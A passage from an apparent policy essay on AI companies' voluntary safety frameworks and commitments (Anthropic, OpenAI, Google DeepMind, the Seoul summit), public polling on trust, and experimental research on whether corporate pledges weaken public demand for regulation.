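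In another Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Companies that meet to compare safety tests can also agree on what to tell lawmakers, so the Forum could be both a lobby and a research body.

### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Under the White House commitments, companies were to look for dangers, and a safety framework also sets out what they will do when they find one. Anthropic (2023) published the first of the three major frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on American rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe.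 A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

To test whether the model can copy itself, testers give it a computer with an internet connection and a task that would take an expert two to eight hours. The policy lists five sample tasks, including adding a feature to open-source software and writing a program that spreads across a small test network. The testers use a version of the model trained to be as helpful as possible, so that it doesn't refuse. Each attempt has a budget of about $1,000.

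A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. It reaches the threshold if it passes half the tasks, which means three out of five. This is a low bar, and deliberately so. Suppose a model has only a 10% chance of success on each try. Its chance of passing a given task is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%, assuming that the attempts are independent. The alarm would probably go off for a model that fails nine times out of ten.

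Anthropic also had to make sure that a model didn't become dangerous between tests. It promised to test every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If D is that danger point, the alarm level is D/6. In the worst case a model sits just below D/6 at one test and gets its next test at

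4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

which is still short of D. With a safety margin of three instead of six, the next test would come at 1.33D, too late. The arithmetic works, but it relies on the tests really going off that early, and Anthropic could only say that it had aimed for this.

Before further training a model that has reached level 3, Anthropic must protect it well enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal it, and that even a government could do so only at significant expense. It must also describe in writing what level 4 would look like. Before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model, leading experts must try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it, spending dozens of hours on each kind of threat. Anthropic must also use automatic filters to detect misuse.

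If the required security is in place, training continues. Otherwise Anthropic pauses and investigates. If it concludes that the model is close to level 3, training stays on hold until the safeguards are ready. If the model has passed the danger point, the company locks down access to the weights and its senior managers consider deleting them. If Anthropic concludes instead that the test was too cautious, it writes a new test, updates the policy and resumes training.

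That last option matters a great deal because the people deciding whether the alarm was false work for the company that has just halted an expensive training run. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic set up. The board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. The policy mentions external audits only in a sketch of what level 4 might require. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, Anthropic could also loosen the rules after talking to governments.

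In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) compared the tests with those that cars and aircraft go through before they reach the market. It hoped other companies would adopt similar rules and start a "race to the top" in which firms had to solve safety problems to compete. It also assured customers that the policy would not "disrupt availability of our products".

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it

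OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on 17 May 2024. Both share the basic design of Anthropic's policy, in which tests give early warning and safeguards depend on the results. They differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
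| Abilities tested | Help with catastrophic misuse; self-copying | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological threats; cyberattacks; speeding up AI research |
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times, as an aim |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Put work on hold or "implement additional protocols" |
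| Who decides | Management, with reports to the board and trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
| Outside checks | Audits suggested for level 4 | Audits when OpenAI's advisory group, leaders or board ask for them | Still to explore |

If a company's models grew a hundredfold in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would require six tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. These counts exclude the extra tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned every three months.

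OpenAI rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and uses the rating after safeguards to decide whether it can release the model. The framework's medium rating includes models that give experts meaningfully better help with making a known chemical or biological weapon. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained the framework's purpose in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science."

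Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive would make the final decisions. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but the leadership could act without it. The main internal check was therefore the board's power to reverse a decision. The framework came out only a month after the board had dismissed Sam Altman, faced a staff revolt and seen him return. After that, the board might hesitate to overrule him about a product launch. Independent auditors would also check the test results, although in its worked examples OpenAI added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

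AI safety specialists gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a mixed but fairly warm welcome. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, approved of deciding in advance, and in public, which test results should block a release. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was very happy that the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high and several parts were very vague. He also warned that it "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics", which is hard for outsiders to check.

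Google DeepMind's version was the most tentative. It listed seven "critical capability levels", such as a model's ability to rent hardware and run more copies of itself there, but didn't specify which safeguards each level required. The company would draw up a response plan after a model had triggered the warning. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the document as exploratory, said the risks were beyond present-day models and aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. They also stressed that strict safeguards could slow innovation. One critic wrote a forum post titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Reed Albergotti was more positive in his column in Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, where he found the progress towards more scientific methods encouraging.

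All three frameworks deal with catastrophes, but many of the public's worries were about more everyday harms, such as misuse of personal data. None of the three sets a threshold for privacy, though the companies had other policies on privacy and bias.

The companies have since revised all three documents. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added separate reports on safeguards, Google DeepMind (2025) made further changes in April 2026, and Anthropic (2026) issued a third version in February 2026.

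### Sixteen companies in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to write frameworks of this kind. They included China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, and others joined later. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below its threshold.

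On paper this was the strongest promise of the period, since the White House commitments had specified no result that would stop a release. But each company would set its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether a model had crossed it. A company could avoid ever having to stop by choosing a threshold it didn't expect to reach. The signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking them, so a company could comply by reporting that none did.

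In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the firms focused on shared standards. Amazon's David Zapolsky described the agreement as part of an effort to establish "global norms", and Google DeepMind's Tom Lue spoke of "important best practices". OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework as an example for others. On the same day, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept its promise on computing power.

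### What the public made of it

Only one of three American polls from the summer of 2023 took place after the White House announcement, though all three are often cited as evidence of what the public thought of the first promises.

| Interviews | Sample | What respondents judged | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 June | Ipsos, 1,023 adults from a randomly recruited panel | Companies developing AI, to do so responsibly | 15% | 83% |
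| 18–21 July | YouGov for AIPI, 1,001 voters | Tech executives, to regulate AI | 13% | 82% |
| 24 July | Ipsos, 1,000 adults from non-random online sources | Tech companies, to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly | 48% | 42% |

In the poll of 24 July, reported in Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), most respondents supported the measures in the commitments. Support was 77% for internal and external security testing, 76% for labels on AI-made content, 72% for better protection of model weights and 70% for research on risks to society. Building AI to address society's biggest challenges had the least support among the measures Ipsos reported, at 64%. In addition, 71% said Congress should turn the commitments into legal requirements.

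On trust they were split. Ipsos's sample was not random, but if it is treated as though it were, with the published design effect of 1.5, its precision is that of about 667 people. The standard error of the gap between two answers to the same question is then

SE = √((0.48 + 0.42 − (0.48 − 0.42)²)/667) ≈ 0.037

This gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so a lead of 6 points for trust could easily be chance.

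The results of the June poll, described in Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), look far more negative. Distrust of the companies was almost equally common among Republicans (86%), independents (83%) and Democrats (81%). The federal government did only a little better, with 72% not trusting it to regulate AI. Ipsos published the two polls a day apart, and its August summary, *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, discusses both the broad support for the commitments and the low trust in companies and government.

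The White House announcement is very unlikely to have raised trust from 15% to 48%. Only 32% of the July respondents had heard about the meeting at which the companies made their commitments. Even if all of them had switched from distrust to trust, the increase would have been 32 points, one less than the gap between the polls. The wording probably explains much of the difference. In July people had to agree or disagree that they trusted companies to uphold "their commitment", which reminded them that a commitment existed and encouraged them to agree. The samples also came from different sources. Reading about the promises in the survey may have made some respondents trust the companies more, but Ipsos had no comparison group that could show this.

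The most quoted figure, that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, came from a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 56% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, leaving 30% with no clear view. Voters also preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up, by 72% to 8%. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 13% did trust the executives, but it put support for slowing down at 82% rather than 72%.

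The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for regulation. In its press release, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), AIPI said that it would advocate for "responsible AI policies" and that policymakers needed to act. It chose to ask voters about executives regulating AI, which is close to asking whether firms should police themselves. Ipsos, which had declared no such cause, found similar distrust in June, so AIPI's result is believable as a measure of the general mood. But YouGov finished the interviews for AIPI's poll on the day of the White House announcement, so the result is almost no evidence of how voters received the announcement.

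In the July Ipsos poll, people who had used an AI chatbot in the past month trusted the companies more than others did, with 67% agreeing that the companies would uphold their commitment. Yet 80% of these users wanted Congress to make the commitments law, and they were apparently no less keen on enforcement than other people. These figures are rough because recent chatbot users made up only about 15% of the public.

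### The safetywashing charge

Sceptics of these announcements complained, plausibly, that companies were getting credit for things they already did or wanted to do. The eighth White House commitment is to build frontier AI that helps society, which the companies would already say they do. The text even recommends red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". Anthropic's policy did not affect its current products, and the company had already promised many of the measures for its current safety level.

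*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* explains that, without monitoring or penalties, a company can sign such promises, change nothing and still give "the illusion" of significant action. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, so it is not good evidence that the company intends to follow through.

The frameworks are harder to judge because their most demanding promises are conditional. A promise to pause training would cost a company a lot of money, but only once a model reached the threshold, so a careless company could make the promise and plan to rewrite the rules later. Anthropic did promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Keeping that promise would cost money immediately, but outsiders could not easily check whether Anthropic was doing so.

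Defenders of the frameworks could point to tests that companies had already run. Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and, with the non-profit Alignment Research Center, for the ability to act on its own. Both tests put it below level 3. Google DeepMind had built a set of tests for dangerous abilities and tried them on its best models. Written thresholds also give critics something specific to examine. Kahn could write the article about OpenAI because the company had put a number in its announcement. And METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* could compare the companies' documents because they address many of the same questions.

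The frameworks also gave governments a model. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies, and 16 companies then agreed in Seoul to write them. Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement and was now advising Elon Musk's company xAI, said that the agreement "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Both comments come from a government press release, which was unlikely to include criticism. But they proved partly right, since California later passed a law requiring the largest developers to have safety frameworks.

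The charge of safetywashing is therefore strongest against the White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, which required little that a company could fail to do. It is weakest against Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, which specify tests, thresholds and consequences, although each company judges its own compliance. Google DeepMind's first version falls between these two groups because it set clear warning levels but did not settle how the company would respond to them. OpenAI apparently broke its pledge of computing power even though the pledge was specific and expensive, which shows that a precise promise is not necessarily more sincere, though it is easier to tell when a company breaks one.

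Even supporters of the promises mostly wanted laws to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul commitments, said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Critics who called the promises safetywashing worried that they would make such measures seem less urgent. In a July 2023 Ipsos poll, a large majority still wanted Congress to act after reading what the companies had promised, but the poll can't show whether support would have been higher without the promises.

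## Do voluntary promises weaken the demand for regulation?

Researchers have measured how voluntary promises by firms in other industries, mostly environmental pledges, affect support for regulation. They use the term "private regulation" for limits that firms voluntarily place on their own conduct. "Crowding out" means that these limits lower support for government regulation, and "crowding in" means that they raise it.

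### How a modest promise could head off a strict law

Suppose an industry expects a new law to cost it $100 million and puts the chance of the law passing at 50%. It launches a voluntary programme for $10 million, and enough voters and legislators relax that the chance falls to 30%. The expected cost of the law has dropped from $50 million to $30 million, so the programme has saved twice what it cost. In general, the promise pays when

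V < (p₀ − p₁) × S

Here V is the cost of the promise, S is the cost of the law, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the law passing without and with the promise. The formula does not include the amount of harm the promise prevents, which matters to the industry only through its effect on p₁.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Egorov and Harstad, models this question as a game between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. Without a regulator, the firm restrains itself because of boycotts, which is good for the activists and bad for the firm. When there is a regulator, the firm restrains itself to pre-empt public rules, and the activists boycott to make those rules more likely. In the paper's published version, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

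Crowding out regulation isn't necessarily bad for society, since firms may be able to solve a problem more cheaply than a government agency. But Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that this depends on the firms making a genuine effort, and that even then the benefits may be smaller than those of a law.

For a promise to work through public opinion, it has to change what people want from government. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, writes this as

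R = R(P(L), M(L))

where R is public demand for a little more government policy and L is how much people think firms are already doing. P is how much good people expect from more government policy, and M is how much they expect further action by firms to cost. As L rises, P falls, since government has less left to fix, and M rises, since firms have presumably taken the cheaper steps already. Both changes reduce R. People judge L partly by whether the firms' measures seem to work and partly by whether they believe the firms, so a promise that nobody believes should have little effect.

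### Pledges on tuna, plastic and pesticides

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens demand for environmental laws among voters, activists and government officials. The study covered six issues, including bluefin tuna, plastic packaging, genetically modified food and an insecticide that may kill bees.

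In the tuna questions, participants first read a short argument for and against a ban on selling bluefin tuna in the United States, and said whether the government should impose one. They answered again after reading that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in some of the waters where the fish live. Malhotra and colleagues randomly varied whether all the companies or only half had agreed, and whether the agreement covered 40% of the waters (an ambitious pledge) or 20% (a modest one). Participants answered a third time after the number of companies was switched from all to half or from half to all.

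The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. Each gave opinions on three of the six issues. The table shows the change in support for regulation, on a 0–100 scale, for the first issue each person saw.

| Pledge | Audubon supporters | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | −20 | −19 |
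| All companies, modest | −16 | −13 |
| Half the companies, ambitious | −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, modest | −3 | 0 |

These large effects occurred among people who care enough about the environment to donate money or sign petitions. The number of companies mattered far more than the ambition of the pledge. Among Audubon supporters, a modest pledge by the whole industry had 60% to 80% of the effect of an ambitious one, depending on whether the issue came first, second or third. An industry trying to avoid a ban would therefore do better to recruit its last few holdouts than to promise more.

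Voters and officials reacted in the same direction. The voters were 1,708 American adults interviewed in April 2014. The officials were surveyed in two samples, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016, and about 9% and 6% of those invited took part. More than three-quarters of the officials worked in local government, and council member, commissioner and mayor were among the most common job titles. In the first sample, the effect did not differ much between local, state and federal officials, but only about 100 of them were federal, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result is good evidence that ordinary politicians can respond to corporate pledges much as voters do, but weaker evidence about members of Congress, who have staff to research an issue and lobbyists on both sides of it.

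It is also somewhat unclear whether the whole industry has to join for a pledge to lower support for regulation. An earlier draft by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined", whereas the published abstract describes it as strongest in that case. The order of the questions may explain the change. Audubon supporters who read about the half-industry pledge after the full one hardly reacted to it, presumably because it looked weak by comparison. When the analysis leaves out the third answer and uses only the first issue, the half-industry pledge lowered support by 8 points if it was ambitious and 6 if it was modest. These figures may be more realistic, because outside a survey people usually hear about one pledge at a time. Among petition signers, the corresponding drop was only 3 points.

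The regulations in these experiments were also strict. Most were outright bans, and participants could not choose a milder law. A participant who stopped supporting a ban on plastic packaging after reading about recycling may still have wanted a legal minimum for recycled content.

### Coca-Cola and Walmart

Kim, Macey and Underhill came to a different conclusion in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for such voluntary corporate efforts.) They ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the US population. The experiments used real companies and material based on the companies' own marketing, rather than asking people to suppose that an industry had acted.

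In the first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. In both groups, some participants read that the company supported a proposed law requiring deposits on bottles, some read that it opposed the law, and the rest read nothing about its position. All of this information was true, because Coca-Cola has supported such laws in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but they didn't make its position on the law more persuasive.

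Coca-Cola's reputation improved, but opinion on regulating it did not change. This result is relevant to AI companies' safety claims because critics of voluntary commitments often assume that improving a company's reputation also weakens support for regulating it.

In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees, partly because few people have firm views on them and partly because this issue had produced the most crowding out in the earlier experiments. They described Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, added praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 in a comparison of people who had read about Walmart with people who had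 not, and by about 5 points in a comparison of the same people's answers before and after.

They explain the small change by two beliefs that pulled in opposite directions:

- **Walmart won't fight the law.** People who read about the company's efforts thought it less likely to oppose regulation, and those who thought this tended to support regulation more.
- **The problem is already being fixed.** They also thought the harm to bees was already being dealt with, and those who thought this tended to support regulation less.

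If these two effects are real, a small average change does not mean that people ignored the pledge. They also suggest that a company could remove the first effect and keep the second by making a pledge and then campaigning loudly against a law. But the evidence for this is limited. Participants weren't randomly assigned to hold either belief, so something else could explain the link between the beliefs and support for regulation. And when Coca-Cola opposed the bottle law in the first study, its pledges did not help it persuade people.

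Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of a whole industry acting together. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, but the result was only marginally significant.

The difference in samples partly explains why an effect that was so large among activists nearly disappeared. A committed environmentalist who starts near the top of the scale has further to fall than an average member of the public. Expectations may also have changed. Kim and colleagues were concerned that, because of publicity about corporate responsibility, people might already believe that companies were making voluntary efforts. If so, they would have learned nothing new from a description of such efforts. The insecticide was also only one of six issues in the original study, and the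 largest of several estimates usually shrinks in a repeat study.

Kim and colleagues provide the better evidence about the general public because they preregistered their studies, used real pledges and chose conditions that favoured a large effect. They did not survey activists or officials, so their studies do not overturn the results for those groups.

*Green Investing and Political Behavior*, a preregistered experiment published in 2026, also found no crowding out, although it concerned people's own choices and not company pledges. Swiss participants could invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a real referendum on a climate law. This offer didn't reduce their support for the law, measured by voting intentions and political donations. If anything, it raised support slightly, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

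### What accusations of greenwashing do

If a voluntary pledge can weaken people's demand for regulation, exposing the pledge as hollow should restore it. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures by Swiss retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell more electric cars. A third read the same account followed by a critical magazine article, which in the retail version said that paper packaging was no better for the environment and that companies' green claims were often "a bold lie".

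The article damaged the companies' credibility. Compared with people who had read the neutral text, those who read the accusation rated the measures 0.68 points less effective on a 7-point scale. They were also more inclined, by 0.48 points, to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. But their support for regulation barely changed. They were not significantly more supportive than readers of the neutral text of either a law requiring companies to report on their progress or a law drastically reducing the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars.

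The effects differed by political leaning. People on the left became less supportive of regulation after reading about the voluntary measures, and the accusation returned their support to roughly its starting level. Among people on the right, the voluntary measures if anything raised support, and the accusation raised it further. Kolcava suggests that right-leaning people may see a law as a minimum standard that follows naturally from what firms already do. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives.

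These splits are exploratory, but they fit the results for Audubon supporters and petition signers. Crowding out seems most likely among people who already favour regulation. Such people are a minority in some debates, but they write to legislators and fund campaigns, so the national average could understate how much a fall in their enthusiasm matters.

Kolcava also found that public opinion was harder to shift on plastic waste than on cars. Most people already wanted strong laws on disposable products, so support had little room to rise. In the car experiment, the accusation raised support for mandatory reporting by 0.27 points compared with the voluntary measures alone.

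### Trust in AI companies and support for limits on AI

Much of the research on AI consists of surveys that compare people who trust the companies with people who don't. The most detailed American one, a 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, combined three questions into an index of trust in the industry. Respondents rated their trust in the companies behind AI systems from 1 to 7, and said whether developers such as OpenAI cared more about safety than profit and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. For the last two questions, "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The index averaged 3.34, somewhat below the midpoint.

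They then estimated how this index related to support for two kinds of policy. The first was slowing AI down through public campaigns and government rules. The second was banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The figures below show how much support changes, in standard deviations, when trust in the industry is one standard deviation higher. The figures adjust for demographics, trust in government and trust in AI products.

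| | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Without perceived risk in the model | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| With perceived risk in the model | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

So people who trust AI companies are less keen on bans, but the link disappears once the comparison is between people who see AI as equally dangerous. The simple correlations tell much the same story. Trust in the industry has a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk, and perceived risk has a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans. If trust were related to bans only through risk, the correlation between them would be

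−0.39 × 0.64 ≈ −0.25

and the actual figure is −0.26. The same calculation for slowing AI down gives −0.23, against an actual −0.41, so trust in companies is related to that policy in some further way.

The survey results fit two explanations. Trusting the companies may make people feel safer, so a ban seems unnecessary. In that case, a convincing safety claim could weaken support for bans, but only by making AI seem less dangerous. Alternatively, people who find AI unthreatening for other reasons may both trust the companies and see no need for a ban, in which case the claim would not affect support for bans.

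*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports their December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and found strong support in all seven countries. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as did those who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to how much people agreed.

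Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and the American survey's can both be right, because the questions were different. Someone who trusts their bank can still think that banks need rules, but might object to a law that stopped banks from lending, which is closer to slowing or banning AI. "AI requires regulation" could mean anything from a labelling rule to a moratorium, so people who trust the firms can agree with it as readily as people who don't. Lundgren and Tallberg also accounted for perceived risk, a step that removed the link with bans in the American survey. And they asked about technology companies in general, which many people probably associate with phones and online shopping.

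They also ran an experiment on who should write the rules. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. A proposal's chance of being chosen was 12 percentage points higher if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points higher if governments would develop it.

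That figure slightly understates the preference. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals named the same kind of rule-maker, so this feature could not affect the choice. Among the pairs that differed, the government version would have won by about 53% to 47%, which is still a modest lead. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Participants as a whole also had no clear preference when the rules concerned the workplace.

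The gap is much wider when American pollsters ask the question directly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The question format probably explains more of the difference than the institute's support for regulation does. A direct question makes people focus on who is in charge, whereas the experiment made them weigh that against other things they cared about. Together, the results suggest that most Americans prefer government rules, but that many would compromise on who makes the rules if the rules put safety first.

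None of this tests whether voluntary promises reduce demand for regulation. A proposal for company-written rules differs from news that companies have already made a promise, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not examine whether such news changes people's support for regulation.

### Labels, guidelines and imagined safeguards

Most experiments that show people reassuring information about AI concern products. The one that comes closest to using an ethics statement is Dorsch and Deroy (2024), *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. It gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" made no significant difference to those judgements, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Because both groups read guidelines with a favourable label,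 the experiment measures the effect of one label over the other, not the effect of having guidelines.

Studies of whether certification labels increase trust have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of this. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, lists more studies that failed to find an effect, along with evidence that security seals made people trust online shops more. It also describes a possible explanation, which is that labels help when trust in the system is below a "tipping point" and add nothing when trust is already above it.

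People's stated views of an AI system can also change without much change in how they use it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in the system (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and made them a little less likely to say they would return, but had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. The study tested warnings rather than reassurances, but its results are a reason to be careful about treating a change in stated trust as a change in behaviour.

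*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the most suggestive experiment. It asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel things. One group read that there were safeguards, another that there were none, and a control group read neither. Participants then answered on a scale from strong opposition to strong support.

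| What members of the public read | Opposed | In support | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60% | 21% | 258 |
| Nothing about safeguards | 34% | 42% | 250 |
| Safeguards in place | 30% | 48% | 260 |

The absence of safeguards raised opposition by 26 points, while their presence lowered it by 4, a difference well within its margin of error of about 8 points. One explanation is that people assume a company has some safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so they learn little from an announcement that it does. If people think about real AI companies in the same way, a company would gain little public support by publishing a new safety framework but could lose a lot if it were reported to have dropped one. But the scenario was about sentient machines, and people may think differently about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

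Companies also risk a backlash if people see through their promises. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of earlier research, reports that overstating a company's ethics to reassure customers or avoid regulation hurts trust. *AI-washing* (2025) tested a related deception, in which companies exaggerate or play down their use of AI, but it studied consumers' moral judgements, not safety or regulation.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

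None of these experiments showed people an AI company's safety announcement and then measured which laws they wanted. The experiments on labels used the right kind of message but measured trust, not support for regulation. The experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta measured support for regulation, but its message was about AI's environmental effects, not a company's promise.

Running the missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take the wording of a real commitment, such as the promise to stop developing a model whose risks are intolerable, and randomly assign people to one of five texts:

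| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral description of AI companies |
| 2 | The promise, made by one leading company |
| 3 | The promise, made by all the leading companies |
| 4 | As in group 3, with an outside audit confirming that they keep it |
| 5 | As in group 3, with a report that one of them has broken it |

Participants would then say how dangerous they think AI is, whether they think companies are dealing with the danger, whether they expect companies to fight regulation, and how much they trust the companies. The first three questions would show whether the opposing effects in the Walmart study also occur with AI. They would also rate their support for several specific laws, from requiring companies to publish test results to banning the most powerful systems, because a promise might weaken support for a ban without affecting support for disclosure. A second interview a month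 later would show whether any effect lasts.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The 3-point rise in the Walmart study was about one-seventh of a standard deviation, so σ/δ is 7 and n comes to about 770. Five groups would need around 3,850 people, which is well within reach of a commercial polling firm. Detecting a 2-point effect would take more than twice as many.

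Officials would be much harder to study. At the 9% response rate of Malhotra's first sample, researchers would have to invite about 17,000 officials to compare just two groups. They could invite fewer by asking each official the same question before and after the promise, as Malhotra and colleagues did, but participants may then guess what the researchers are looking for.

### How far the environmental results carry over

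Crowding out seems possible in AI, judging by the number of companies that made commitments. The seven companies that signed the first White House commitments and the 16 that signed in Seoul included most of the leading developers. Although some developers never signed, that is closer to the "all companies" version of the tuna question than to the "half" version. The AI commitments were also fairly modest. Modest pledges had a weaker effect among activists, but a modest pledge by a whole industry still had more than half the effect of an ambitious one.

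However, participants answering the tuna question were told to assume that companies had taken the steps they promised. Real announcements don't guarantee that companies will follow through, and many people are already suspicious. When Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. In Kolcava's terms, a promise from a distrusted source should raise L very little. Exposing a broken promise would also have little effect on people who never believed it.

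A large effect is also less likely because AI is a prominent issue. Kim and colleagues chose an obscure insecticide because they expected opinions on a prominent issue to be harder to shift, and Kolcava found the least movement on plastic waste, where many people already wanted strong laws. Since 2023 AI has been more like plastic waste, with high general support for regulation among both people who trust the companies and people who don't. Opinions about particular rules are probably easier to change, though, because few people have thought about whether a developer should have to publish its test results or let auditors in. If a safety announcement does shift opinion, it will most likely be opinion about these rules.

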